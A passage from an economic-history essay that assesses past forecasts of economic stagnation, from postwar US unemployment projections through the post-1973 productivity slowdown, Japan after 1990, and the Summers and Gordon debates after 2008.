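| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 |
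| Unemployed (the remainder) | 8.1 | 2.7 |

The armed forces had shrunk by 3 million more than planned, but the total labour force, which included them, was also 3.6 million smaller than forecast. Many war workers had gone home, and many veterans were resting before they looked for work. As a result, the forecast for the civilian labour force was only about 1 percent too high, but the forecast for civilian jobs was 4.8 million too low. That error was only about 9 percent of the 51.3 million people with civilian jobs, but it was far more than the 2.7 million who were out of work. Hagen had been about right that output per hour would fall by 6 percent, so most of the error in jobs came from the error in output.

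Wladimir Woytinsky, a government economist who had predicted a boom, thought this problem made the method useless. In *Comments on "Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period"* by Woytinsky, Nienstaedt and colleagues (1947), he put the plausible error at 3 percent for the labour force and 10 percent for employment. If the two errors compounded, a forecast of unemployment could be wrong by 8 million in either direction. Hagen replied that unemployment is a small remainder however one forecasts it, and that one bad result is weak evidence of how a method will perform in future. He was right about the arithmetic, but it also means that a single figure of 8.1 million was far too precise to guide policy.

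Output did fall steeply after the war. Sapir roughly estimated that it dropped about 15 percent, adjusted for prices, between the first half of 1945 and the first quarter of 1946. Official figures cited by the Independent Institute show real GDP falling by 20.6 percent in 1946, more than in any year of the Great Depression. The institute calls this depression spurious, and much of the lost output was indeed weapons that nobody needed any more. Over those months the armed forces shrank by 7 million while civilian employment hardly changed. Unemployment stayed low largely because the labour force shrank by 5.4 million. A forecast of only a large fall in measured output would have been right, but Hagen and his colleagues predicted mass unemployment and weak demand, and the economy had labour shortages and inflation instead.

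### Which forecasters were right

Lawrence Klein, who later won a Nobel prize for his economic models, published a post-mortem in 1946. Econlib (2012) quotes him as saying that economists who warned of deflation should have been recommending "precisely opposite economic policy". Klein blamed their method of forecasting consumer spending. During the war, people who could not buy cars or refrigerators had saved the money, and their spending on non-durables had stayed close to its pre-war relation to income. Hagen assumed this would continue while durable goods remained scarce. Klein thought people first decide how much to spend in total and then choose what to buy, so money they could not spend on cars would go on clothes and restaurant meals.

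Sapir tested this by putting a pre-war equation for total consumer spending into Hagen's model. This raised the output forecast for the last quarter of 1945 from $165 billion to $177 billion. Actual output was $185 billion, so the change removed about 60 percent of the error. It removed less than 40 percent for the first quarter of 1946, so Klein had found a large part of the problem but not all of it.

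Hagen could also argue that his projection was conditional and that some of its conditions had not held. Congress cut taxes by more than he had assumed, payments to veterans were higher, and the government relaxed its controls on prices and wages. All of this left households with more money to spend at any given level of output. Sapir estimated that using the correct figure for disposable income would have lowered the unemployment forecast for early 1946 by about 3 million. The forecast would still have been about 5 million, nearly twice the actual number. Some of the extra income also had nothing to do with policy, so this defence accounts for at most a little over half of the error.

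Many economists did foresee the boom. Woytinsky counted about thirty forecasts, and about half of them pointed towards inflation. His own forecast, in *Postwar Economic Perspectives*, started from what had happened after the First World War. He reasoned that people save for a rainy day in peacetime but for a "bright day" in wartime, when they look forward to buying a car or a house. He expected unemployment of 2.3 million in August 1946, and the census figure was 2.1 million. The Econometric Institute, a private forecasting firm, expected 2.3 million in May, which matched the actual figure.

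Some of these successful forecasts were less accurate than they seem. Woytinsky's forecast of output for 1946 was $5 billion lower than Hagen's, and his unemployment figure was good only because he also expected productivity to fall much more sharply than it did. Rufus Tucker, who published a forecast in January 1945, overestimated output for the year to June 1946 by about as much as Hagen underestimated it, though Tucker's error would have led to better policy than Hagen's. These forecasters all took postponed demand seriously, and that mattered more than the precision of their numbers.

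Woytinsky also noticed that nearly all the forecasters who got it wrong were followers of Keynes, and he suspected that they liked the political implications of their model. The pattern is hard to dismiss, but it had exceptions. Klein, also a Keynesian, used a model in the summer of 1945 to forecast inflation and low unemployment, though he kept the results to himself. Josef Steindl correctly predicted a boom based on postponed demand, and later wrote a book arguing that American capitalism tended to stagnate. Believing in secular stagnation therefore did not imply forecasting a depression for 1946, because the theory concerns what happens after postponed demand has run out.

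### The boom and the population forecast

The boom lasted longer than the few years it should have taken to use up the backlog. Fogel recounts that the recession of 1945 lasted eight months and was followed by 37 months of expansion. The next recession lasted 11 months, and the expansion after it 45. By 1953 unemployment was below 3 percent and civilian employment was 15 percent above its wartime peak. In Western Europe, income per head grew by about 3.8 percent a year during what economists now call the Golden Age, twice the long-run average for the leading economies.

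Population growth, whose decline was one of the main premises of Hansen's 1938 argument, also recovered. The forecasts he relied on implied that the population would grow by only a little over 5 million in the 1940s. According to the census, it grew from 131.7 million in 1940 to 150.7 million in 1950. That increase of 19 million was more than three and a half times the forecast, and the population grew by another 28 million in the 1950s.

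Davis called this upsurge "wholly unexpected" in *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*. It began with a rise in marriage, as the share of women aged 20 to 24 who were married went from 51 percent in 1940 to 66 percent in 1950. Demographers kept underestimating births even after the baby boom had started. In August 1950 the Census Bureau published three projections, and births over the decade were 5 percent above the highest of them. In 1920 Pearl and Reed had forecast the American population by fitting a logistic curve, which assumes that growth slows as the total approaches a ceiling. The curve matched the census fairly closely until 1950, but the population then rose far above it, so three decades of good fit had not shown that the ceiling was real.

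The forecast population growth of 5 million would have been about 0.4 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 1.4 percent. If capital is worth three years' income, an extra percentage point of growth requires extra net investment of 3 percent of income each year, which is a large amount. This partly excuses Hansen, because he had predicted that investment would be too low in an economy whose population was barely growing, and the post-war economy did not test that prediction. He was still too confident in treating a population forecast as a fixed fact about the future.

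### What caused the boom

The baby boom is a poor explanation for how the economic boom started, because private spending surged in late 1945 and early 1946, before most of the extra children were born. New households needed homes and furniture straight away, but the demand for schools and larger houses came later. Prosperity also probably caused some of the births. Davis expected a severe depression to reduce marriages and fertility, and the same reasoning suggests that good times had raised them. Population growth is a more convincing explanation for why the boom lasted. School enrolment, for instance, rose by nearly half in the 1950s, from 28.7 million to 42.7 million.

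Postponed demand fits the timing much better. Americans increased their spending by saving less of their current income. Sapir's data imply that households saved about 27 percent of their disposable income in the first half of 1945 and about 12 percent in the first quarter of 1946. Their income fell slightly over that period, while their spending rose by nearly $18 billion a year. The figures do not support the usual explanation that Americans spent their wartime savings. In a survey in early 1946, most families said they did not want to use their savings for consumer goods that year. A tenth of households also held 60 percent of the savings. The wartime savings could still have mattered, because a family with money in the bank may have felt less need to save more, but the survey did not cover this.

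A fall in the savings rate can give spending only a one-time lift. To keep growing at full employment, the economy also needed firms to invest, and Hansen had been most pessimistic about investment. According to a history of the recovery from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gross private investment rose from $10.6 billion in 1945 to $46.0 billion in 1948, or from 5.0 to 17.9 percent of output, compared with nearly 16 percent in the late 1920s. By 1950 the personal savings rate was more than twice what it had been before the Depression, but the economy was still close to full employment, with investment absorbing more saving than it had in the 1920s.

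Only some of that investment was catching up after the war. Before the war ended, the Department of Commerce asked manufacturers what they planned to spend on new plant and equipment in the year after victory in Europe. They planned to invest $4.5 billion, two and a half times their yearly average for 1929 to 1940. The sales they expected were consistent with an output of only $150 billion, so firms saw plenty worth buying even while they expected a fairly weak economy. Hagen used this survey to set his investment figures. But his model had no investment function, so it could not capture firms raising their plans again when sales beat expectations, as seems to have happened.

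Technology helps to explain why firms kept investing after they had replaced worn-out machines. Most of the industries that Field considered ready to expand by 1941 had to wait until after the war. Storm, in *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth*, adds suburban growth, more equal incomes and a rise in research spending, much of it for the Cold War. More equal incomes are the weakest of these explanations. If they had fixed a shortage of demand by getting people to save less, the savings rate should have ended up below its 1920s level.

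### Whether a larger government proved Hansen right

Backhouse and Boianovsky recount that in the 1950s Hansen argued that the post-war boom had confirmed his thesis, because the government was now spending on the scale he had said would be necessary. The economist William Fellner took the opposite view. Alan Sweezy later restated Hansen's case, saying Hansen had claimed only that full employment would not last unless the government played a larger role than before the Depression, so full employment alongside much higher federal spending could hardly prove him wrong.

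The first years of peace are a fairly good test of this because government spending fell so sharply. Between the first and second halves of 1945, it dropped by about $29 billion a year, while private spending rose by about $14 billion. If Samuelson's limit of $10 billion was a yearly rate, the government exceeded it by half, and no slump followed. The Cato history puts spending by all levels of government at 16 to 19 percent of GDP just after the war, up from 14 to 16 percent before it. An increase of about three percentage points seems too small to explain the difference between mass unemployment and a labour shortage. Even with Hagen's multiplier of 1.42, it would add only about 4 percent to output.

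Hansen's defence is stronger for the 1950s. By 1958 the federal share of GDP was more than twice its Depression level, and unemployment had been lowest in 1953, after three years of war in Korea. Backhouse and Boianovsky also note that unemployment at successive business peaks rose from 2.5 percent to 4 and then 5 percent, roughly as a stagnationist would expect as the post-war backlog faded.

But the economist Bert Hickman, whose work the Cato history summarises, found that federal spending was the least stable major part of demand in those years. It moved with defence needs, and its swings often caused short-term instability. Growth in the government's share of spending had mostly replaced consumer spending, so private investment was still large enough to drag the economy down if it collapsed as it had after 1929, but it did not. This counts against the idea that the government's growth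 alone had made the economy safe, though steady defence orders may have given firms some of the confidence to invest.

Hansen's claim about the 1950s is best treated as unresolved, because nobody can know how the decade would have gone without the Cold War. The evidence against his claim that private investment had run short of outlets is much stronger, because investment recovered while the government was making the deepest spending cuts in its history. Economists were still debating secular stagnation when the boom was well under way. Fogel searched a large archive of scholarly journals and found 65 articles on it from 1941 to 1950 and 59 from the following decade. The number didn't fall by half until the 1960s.

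## The slowdown after 1973 and the pessimism of the computer age

By the end of the 1960s, the American economy had grown fast for so long that official forecasters expected the boom to continue. In *The U.S. Economy in 1980* (1970), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that national output would grow by 4.3 percent a year through the 1970s and output per hour by 3 percent, only slightly less than in the 1960s. *Uses of the National Output* (1970), a chapter of the president's economic report, projected that real income per head would rise by another 20 percent by 1975, or about 3 percent a year. Time reported in *Nixon's Budget* that the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) expected inflation to fall to 1.5 percent by the end of 1971 and output to grow by 4.3 percent a year after that, with unemployment at 3.8 percent.

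Instead, productivity growth halved and stayed low for more than twenty years. The figures below come from the Federal Reserve, which used a series built by the economist John Fernald. Apart from rounding, the last three rows add up to growth in output per hour.

| Percent a year | 1948–1973 | 1974–1995 | 1996–2003 | 2004–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.21 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 1.30 |
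| TFP | 2.08 | 0.53 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| More capital per hour | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| Better-qualified workers | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Output per hour doubles in 22 years at the first of these rates and in 47 years at the second. By 1995 an hour of American work produced about 31 percent less than it would have if the post-war rate had continued. The last period includes the financial crisis, but growth had slowed before then. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, puts TFP growth in the business sector at 0.63 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. Labour productivity in those years grew only modestly faster than it had from 1973 to 1995.

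Slower TFP growth accounts for about nine-tenths of the slowdown after 1973, which makes it a very different problem from the one Hansen described. Unemployment rose in the 1970s, but so did inflation, and a simple shortage of demand should have held prices down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs* shows no TFP growth from 1973 to 1981 and growth of 0.7 percent a year from 1981 to 1997. Alexander Field, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The history of U.S. productivity, in a nutshell*, says TFP growth came to an almost complete halt between 1973 and 1995, which is accurate for the 1970s but a little strong for the later years.

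### How long the break went unnoticed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics later checked its own forecasts. *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment* (Tschetter, 1984) found that the 1970 projection had put 1980 output 17.3 percent above the actual figure, an error of about 1.3 percentage points a year over twelve years. Part of the gap arose from the 1980 recession, but most of it came from productivity. Overestimating productivity would alone have made the projection $251 billion too high, in 1972 prices, compared with a total error of $255 billion. The bureau had also underestimated the labour force, which would alone have made the projection $125 billion too low, but it roughly offset this error by expecting less unemployment and longer working hours than actually occurred.

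The bureau's next projection, published in December 1973, was 16.6 percent too high, almost as far off as the previous one. The bureau assumed that productivity growth would speed up considerably, just as the slowdown was beginning. Even the 1976 projection was about 9 percent too high.

The CEA also lowered its estimate of trend productivity growth slowly. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the estimates the CEA published at the time, which were 2.8 percent in 1970, 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Academic economists did not begin to agree that there had been a slowdown until the late 1970s.

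This delay was more reasonable than it looks. Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and Edge and colleagues found that its typical variation was about as large as the whole shift in the trend. A bad year could be the start of a slowdown or just a bad year. They showed that a simple rule reproduces economists' forecasts in this period very well:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (this year's growth − old estimate)

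λ determines how much a forecaster revises the estimated trend after one year's surprise, and the main estimate for it was 0.115. Suppose the trend falls from 3 percent to 1.5 percent and growth is then exactly 1.5 percent every year. After five years the forecaster's estimate is still 2.3 percent, and after ten years it is 1.9 percent. With a larger λ, the forecaster would detect a real break sooner but would also mistake many ordinary bad years for one.

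The delay in recognizing the slowdown did economic harm. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate describe a popular explanation for the high inflation of the 1970s, in which the Federal Reserve greatly overestimated how much the economy could produce and so stimulated it too much. The forecasters of 1945 had made the opposite mistake when they expected unemployment before what turned out to be a period of shortages.

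Economists had recognised the slowdown by 1980, but Gordon (1980), in *Postwar Macroeconomics*, called its causes one of the major unexplained puzzles in the field. Total output had slowed less than productivity because the baby-boom generation and more women took jobs, which greatly increased total hours worked. The new workers' inexperience was one suspected cause of the productivity slowdown. Another was the rise in oil prices, but oil became cheap again in the 1980s and productivity growth stayed low.

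Measurement error may explain part of the slowdown. Fogel pointed out in *Catching Up with the Economy* that statisticians measured the output of services such as health care by their inputs, so they could not properly count improvements in quality. He thought true growth was probably a good deal higher than the official rate. But missed improvements can explain a slowdown only if statisticians missed more of them after 1973 than before. This is possible, because services were a growing part of the economy, but the effect would have to be very large to account for a fall of 1.7 points a year.

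### What the pessimists of 1987 to 1992 predicted

Firms spent heavily on computers in the 1980s, but productivity growth did not recover. In a 1987 book review, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark, which became known as the Solow paradox, correctly described the data up to 1987. People often cite it as a failed prediction, but Solow did not say that computers would never raise productivity.

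Later research makes the paradox look smaller. The Economic Policy Institute's *Contributions to growth in labor productivity, 1973–2008*, which adapts figures by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, divides growth by source. From 1973 to 1995, output per hour grew by 1.47 percent a year. Investment in information technology (IT) contributed 0.46 percentage points, and technical progress in the industries that make IT contributed another 0.28. So IT already accounted for half of the growth on average. This was not visible in the total because growth from other sources had become so weak.

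In *The Age of Diminished Expectations* (1990), Paul Krugman forecast that the slow productivity growth of the 1970s and 1980s would continue, since nobody had established what had caused it and he saw no policy likely to reverse it. He was making a claim about supply, not predicting mass unemployment, and he thought the country could continue this way for years without a crisis. The forecast held for about five years, then failed when productivity growth doubled after 1995.

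The recession of 1990–91 made the mood worse. It was short and fairly mild, but unemployment kept rising for more than a year after it ended and reached 7.8 percent in June 1992. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said heavy debts and cautious banks were strong headwinds for the economy. He saw these problems as temporary and predicted a slow recovery, which is what happened. Others took the lack of jobs as a sign that the economy had changed permanently, but unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent by 2000.

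Official long-range projections also became gloomier. In the mid-1980s, *The economic outlook to 1995* (Su, 1985) projected output growth of 2.9 percent a year and assumed that productivity would accelerate. By around 1990, the official projections for the next ten to fifteen years had fallen to 2.3 percent. Output actually grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, according to *The U.S. economy to 2010* (Su, 2001). Over a decade, output would grow by 26 percent at the projected rate and by 37 percent at the actual rate. Statisticians changed how they measured output in the meantime, so the comparison is not exact, but the projections were clearly too low.

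### The electric motor as a precedent

The economic historian Paul David looked at the same weak figures in 1990 and drew a more hopeful conclusion. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, he compared computers with electric power. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1919. David wrote that an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about electricity.

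Much of the delay came from the way factories were designed. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and building upwards kept the shafts short. The first factories to switch to electricity often just replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and shut down one machine without stopping the rest.

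This usually meant building a new factory, so an owner whose old one still worked had good reason to wait. Engineers and managers also needed time to learn what they could do with the new layout. American output per hour grew by 1.73 percent a year from 1890 to 1918 and by 2.73 percent from 1919 to 1929, according to the Federal Reserve. That timing fits David's account, although other things besides electricity also changed in the 1920s.

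David turned out to be right about computers, but his comparison gave no way to predict when the gains would arrive. The forty-year delay between invention and gains was a single case, and there is no reason for computers to take equally long. Because the argument includes no date, anyone can also use it to defend a disappointing technology indefinitely, which matters now that people use it to explain delayed gains from AI. The mechanism he proposed can still be tested. If David was right, the gains from computers should have been largest in industries that used them heavily, and they should have come some time after those industries bought the equipment.

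### Chips, computers and reorganised shops

The first part of the revival came from making and buying computers. According to Economic Policy Institute figures, output per hour grew 1.04 percentage points a year faster from 1995 to 2000 than from 1973 to 1995. Faster investment in IT added 0.63 points and faster technical progress in the IT industries added 0.47, together slightly more than the whole acceleration. Other technical progress added 0.23 points, and the remaining items subtracted 0.29.

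The two contributions are linked. As manufacturers learned to make much better chips for the same money, their own productivity rose. Computers also became cheaper, so firms everywhere bought more of them, and each worker had more equipment. Growth accounts count this second effect as capital, not TFP.

None of this required any reorganisation, so the late 1990s alone are weak evidence for David's argument, and the years after 2000 are better evidence. Fernald grouped industries by how much IT they used. TFP growth in the heavy users picked up only modestly in the late 1990s and then surged from 2000 to 2004, after the investment boom had ended. Industries that used little IT saw no comparable swing.

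Reorganisation can explain the delay. While a firm redesigns its warehouses or retrains its staff, it uses labour that could have produced something for sale, and statisticians do not count the new way of working as output. Measured productivity therefore falls a little at first and rises later, when the changes start to raise output and the firm spends less on them. Oliner, Sichel and Kevin Stiroh, in a study Fernald cites, attribute almost two-thirds of the increase in TFP growth outside the IT industries after 2000 to this effect. Some of that increase came from firms spending less on reorganisation, so that part could not last.

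Retailing is the usual example. Large chains used barcodes, scanners and computer networks to track what each shop sold and to reorder stock automatically, which let them run bigger shops and fewer, larger warehouses. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all of the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. David described a similar pattern with electricity, where much of the gain came only after new factories were built.

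Forecasters were as slow to see the revival as they had been to see the slowdown. Edge and colleagues report that in 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, put trend productivity growth at 1.1 percent, roughly the average of the previous 23 years. The CEA's estimate was 1.2 percent in 1995 and 1.3 percent in early 1999, then rose to 2.0 percent in one year. Data revisions contributed to the increase, because the first published figures had understated productivity growth in the late 1990s.

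### Why the revival ended

The faster growth lasted until about 2004. Since the slowdown came at least three years before the financial crisis, the crisis can't have caused it. Fernald also checked whether the housing boom caused the slowdown. TFP did fall faster after 2004 in construction, property, finance and natural resources, but TFP growth slowed by even more in the other three-quarters of the business economy. The slowdown was largest in industries that made IT or used it heavily, the same ones that had led the revival.

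Fernald concludes that IT raised the level of productivity once, over several years, without permanently raising its growth rate. If reorganising an industry makes it 10 percent more productive over ten years, its productivity grows about 1 percentage point a year faster during those years. After that, the industry keeps the 10 percent gain but the extra growth stops. For example, a retail chain can replace its old shops with efficient ones only once, and then it has to look for smaller improvements.

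Some economists suspected that the statistics missed the value of free online services such as search and video. Fernald uses an estimate that these were worth about $300 billion a year to American consumers, or 2 percent of output. Even if all of that value had appeared within ten years, it would have added only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, while labour productivity growth had fallen by about 1.5 points. Most of the slowdown was therefore real. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) summarises official growth accounts in which TFP explains 60 to 65 percent of the slowdown.

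Forecasters missed this turn as well. In 2001, Su projected that output would grow 3.4 percent a year up to 2010, faster than in the 1990s. It actually grew a little under 2 percent a year, partly because of the financial crisis. The next table compares the CEA's estimates of trend productivity growth with what followed. The first row is only a rough comparison because the 1970 estimate covers the whole economy, while the other figures cover business outside farming.

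| CEA estimate of the trend | Percent a year | What followed | Percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 | 1974–1995 | 1.5 |
| 1995 | 1.2 | 1996–2003 | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 2.1 | 2004–2016 | 1.4 |

The CEA was too optimistic in 1970, too pessimistic in 1995 and too optimistic again in 2004. In the first two cases its estimate was close to recent growth, which then changed. In 2004 it expected productivity to grow more slowly than during the revival, but growth slowed more than it expected. The first two errors seem to reflect an assumption that the current trend would continue more than a bias towards pessimism. Forecasters keep making that assumption because it works well in most years.

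Pessimists who said in 1990 that the post-war growth rate would not return permanently were right, at least up to 2016. Output per hour grew by about 1.8 percent a year on average from 1974 to 2016, even including the revival of 1995 to 2004, compared with 3.2 percent before. Fernald regards the slower pace as normal and the revival as the exception. But pessimists who said that computers would make no visible difference were wrong within ten years.

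### Japan after 1990

In the late 1980s many commentators expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japanese share prices then fell about 60 percent between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, and land prices declined for more than a decade. Growth never returned to its old rate. The Bank of Japan cut its interest rate to almost zero in 1999, consumer prices fell, and unemployment rose from about 2 percent to over 5 percent. A warning in 1991 that the economy would not bounce back would have been right.

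How badly Japan did after that depends on what output is divided by. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) compared Japan with other rich countries from 1991 to 2019, defining working-age adults as people aged 15 to 64.

| Average growth, 1991–2019, percent a year | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.83 | 2.58 |
| Output per person | 0.76 | 1.63 |
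| Output per working-age adult | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| Output per hour worked | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| Number of working-age adults | −0.54 | 0.91 |

Japan's total output grew less than a third as fast as that of the United States, but its output per working-age adult grew almost as fast, and faster than in France or Italy. Japan had about 14 percent fewer working-age adults in 2019 than in 1991. To match American growth in total output, it would have had to raise output per working-age adult by 3.12 percent a year. The decline in working-age adults had little to do with the crash, since Japan's birth rate had dropped below replacement level in 1974, when the economy was still booming.

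The economist Scott Sumner objects to this measure in *Japan is not doing well*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion. Many Japanese people work past 65, so the measure includes what they produce but leaves them out of the population. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that 25.3 percent of older people worked in both 1991 and 2019, but there were far more older people by 2019, so this doesn't fully answer him. Output per hour is a better reply because it counts everyone's hours, and it shows nearly the same gap between the two countries.

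The starting year also matters. From 1998 to 2019, output per working-age adult grew by 31.9 percent in Japan and 29.5 percent in the United States, but starting in 1998 leaves out the worst years after the crash. The figures for the two periods together imply that Japan fell about 9 percent behind the United States between 1991 and 1998 and made up very little of it afterwards. On this measure, the crash looks like a lasting drop relative to the United States, followed by growth at about the American rate. Even that growth was disappointing, because Japan had been catching up until 1991 and its output per hour was still well below the American level that year.

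Japan is also the closest thing to a test of Hansen's argument about population. Its number of working-age adults grew 1.45 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the United States. If capital is worth three years' income, the annual investment needed to keep capital in step with the workforce was lower in Japan by over 4 percent of income. This is the gap in demand Hansen feared, and Japan had the near-zero interest rates and large government deficits one would expect with it. The banking crisis that followed the crash could have produced the same conditions in the 1990s, but it is a weaker explanation for why interest rates were still close to zero in 2019, when unemployment had fallen back to about 2.4 percent.

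## The stagnation warning after the 2008 crisis

By late 2013 the American recession had been over for more than four years, but unemployment was still about 7 percent and the Federal Reserve's interest rate was close to zero. The American economy had begun to look like Japan's. Two warnings from those years became famous. Lawrence Summers warned of a lasting shortage of demand, and Robert Gordon warned that supply would grow slowly because new inventions were raising output less than earlier ones had and other sources of growth were running out.

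### Summers's argument about interest rates

Summers made his case at an International Monetary Fund (IMF) conference in November 2013. He asked the audience to suppose that the real interest rate consistent with full employment had fallen to "negative 2 percent or negative 3 percent" in the mid-2000s, as The Fiscal Times' *Larry Summers on Why Our Economy Needs More Bubbles* (2013) reports. A central bank with 2 percent inflation could not reach a real rate of negative 3 percent.

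Summers's most interesting evidence came from before the crisis. A housing bubble and easy credit should have overheated the economy in the 2000s, yet growth and employment were only decent. He inferred that both would have been poor without the bubble. On this view, the crash only partly explained the weak recovery, and time alone would not fix it.

*Secular Stagnation or Technological Lull?* (Ramey, 2020) summarises the causes Summers later gave. Ageing and inequality had made people save more. Firms had less reason to invest because the labour force was growing slowly and new technology needed less physical capital. Online shopping, for instance, reduces the need to build shops. His main remedy was government borrowing and spending, which would use up some of the excess saving and so raise the natural rate.

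Summers set no date by which his warning should come true, and his definition also makes it hard to judge whether it did. In *The threat of secular stagnation has not gone away*, he describes a long period in which only unsustainable financial conditions can produce satisfactory growth. Full employment alone does not refute that, because it may have depended on such conditions.

### How the natural rate can fall below zero

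In the standard models of the time, one representative household's patience fixed the long-run interest rate, so a shock could push the rate below zero for a few years but not for decades. Mainly Macro (2014) explained that a simple model with only workers and pensioners does not produce a lasting negative rate either. The economists Gauti Eggertsson and Neil Mehrotra produced one by adding young people to the model who want to borrow more than lenders will allow.

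*A Model of Secular Stagnation* (Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins, 2017) gives the full version. In the model, people live through three stages of perhaps twenty years each. The young borrow, the middle-aged repay their debts and save, and the old spend their savings. The simplest form of the model has no machines or land, so the middle-aged can save only by lending to the young.

Suppose each middle-aged person earns 100 and the old earn nothing. People value spending in middle age and old age equally, so they save half of what is left after repaying their debts. Lenders let each young person promise to repay at most 30. A middle-aged person therefore repays 30 and lends half of the remaining 70, which is 35. If the young and middle-aged generations are the same size, each lender gets back only 30. That is a loss of 14 percent over twenty years, or about 0.8 percent a year, but lenders have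 no better way to provide for old age.

| Situation | Lent by each saver | Repaid to each saver | Real rate, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 young people per 100 middle-aged, limit of 30 | 35 | 42 | 0.9 |
| Equal generations, limit of 30 | 35 | 30 | −0.8 |
| Limit falls to 25, first generation | 35 | 25 | −1.7 |
| Limit stays at 25, later generations | 37.5 | 25 | −2.0 |

With these assumptions the general formula is

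1 + r = 2 × (1 + g) × D ÷ (Y − D₋₁)

where r is the real return over twenty years, g is the growth of the population from one generation to the next, D is the most a young person can promise to repay, Y is middle-aged income and D₋₁ is the debt the middle-aged took on when young. Slower population growth lowers the rate because there are fewer borrowers for each saver. In the fuller model longer lives lower it too, since people save more for retirement.

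In earlier models, a tightening of credit like the one in 2008 pushed the interest rate down only until borrowers had paid off their excess debt. In the last two rows of the table, the rate falls further after they have paid it off, because people who borrowed less when young reach middle age with more money to save.

A negative natural rate is harmless if the central bank allows enough inflation. If it doesn't, and wages are slow to fall, output stays below potential. A small rise in the inflation target may have no effect. For example, if the natural rate is minus 4 percent, raising the target from 2 to 3 percent still leaves the lowest possible real rate too high.

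Eggertsson and colleagues then built a larger model with 56 age groups, capital and realistic incomes, and fitted it to the American economy of 2015. They estimated a natural rate between about −1.5 and −2.2 percent, depending on how far they assumed output was below potential. In the model, lower fertility, longer lives and slower productivity growth had each reduced the real rate by nearly 2 points since 1970. Because they chose the settings to match an economy that already had very low rates, the result shows that a negative natural rate was plausible but does not show that it would last. They expected the rate to stay low or negative for the foreseeable future if projections for fertility and productivity held.

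### Gordon's argument about growth

In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) asked how fast the economy would have grown without the financial crisis. He used his 2006 forecast that real output per head would grow by 1.4 percent a year from 2007 to 2027, down from 1.8 percent a year over the previous two decades.

Gordon thought that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century had produced gains from changes that could happen only once, such as replacing a city's horses with cars or moving a country's people off the farm. Computers had done much less for productivity. In 2012 American workers produced $53.90 an hour, in 2005 prices. If the slow trend of 1972 to 1996 had continued, they would have produced $49.60, so the revival in growth from computers had added about 9 percent. If the trend of 1948 to 1972 had continued, they would have produced $83.20.

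He also asked audiences to imagine choosing between two options. They could keep running water and indoor toilets but give up everything invented since 2002, or keep the new devices and carry their water in from outside. Audiences laughed because the choice was so easy. The thought experiment is a good argument for the importance of plumbing, but a weaker one about the future, because it compares a mature invention with devices that were at most ten years old.

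Gordon then subtracted the effects of six "headwinds" from the earlier growth rate of 1.8 percent.

| After allowing for | Growth left, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Baby boomers retiring | 1.6 |
| Education levels no longer rising | 1.4 |
| Rising inequality | 0.9 |
| Competition from cheaper labour abroad | 0.7 |
| Higher energy taxes | 0.5 |
| Households and government repaying debt | 0.2 |

The first two rows of the table show growth in output per head, while the rest refer to what the bottom 99 percent of earners can consume, so the 0.2 percent is not a forecast of economic growth. Gordon said he chose that number for its shock value, because it was roughly Britain's growth rate from 1300 to 1700. Only the 1.4 percent and the projections in his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, can be scored. In the book, he projected that from 2015 to 2040 output per hour would grow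 by 1.2 percent a year and output per head by 0.8 percent.

### Three replies

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve until early 2014, answered Summers on his blog in spring 2015. He repeated Paul Samuelson's old argument that if real interest rates were going to stay negative forever, it would pay to level the Rocky Mountains to save the fuel that trains and cars burn climbing them. Some investment should therefore always be worth making. He also thought Summers had neglected other countries. China and the oil exporters had been saving more than they invested at home and lending the difference abroad. This lowered American interest rates, and the matching trade deficit drew spending out of the country, so a housing bubble could coexist with an economy that was not overheating. Governments could change the policies behind this excess saving, so low rates need not be permanent.

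One weakness in the point about the Rocky Mountains is that building a tunnel or a factory is riskier than buying a government bond. In *Talking Interest Rates with Ricardo Caballero*, Krugman (2026) discusses this difference with Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Caballero argues that after about 2000 the return on capital stayed fairly stable while the return on safe assets kept falling, because savers wanted more safe assets than the world could supply. If so, there were still profitable things to build, and low bond rates were a poor guide to how many. Krugman once favoured the idea that good investments had run short, but now thinks Caballero may have been right.

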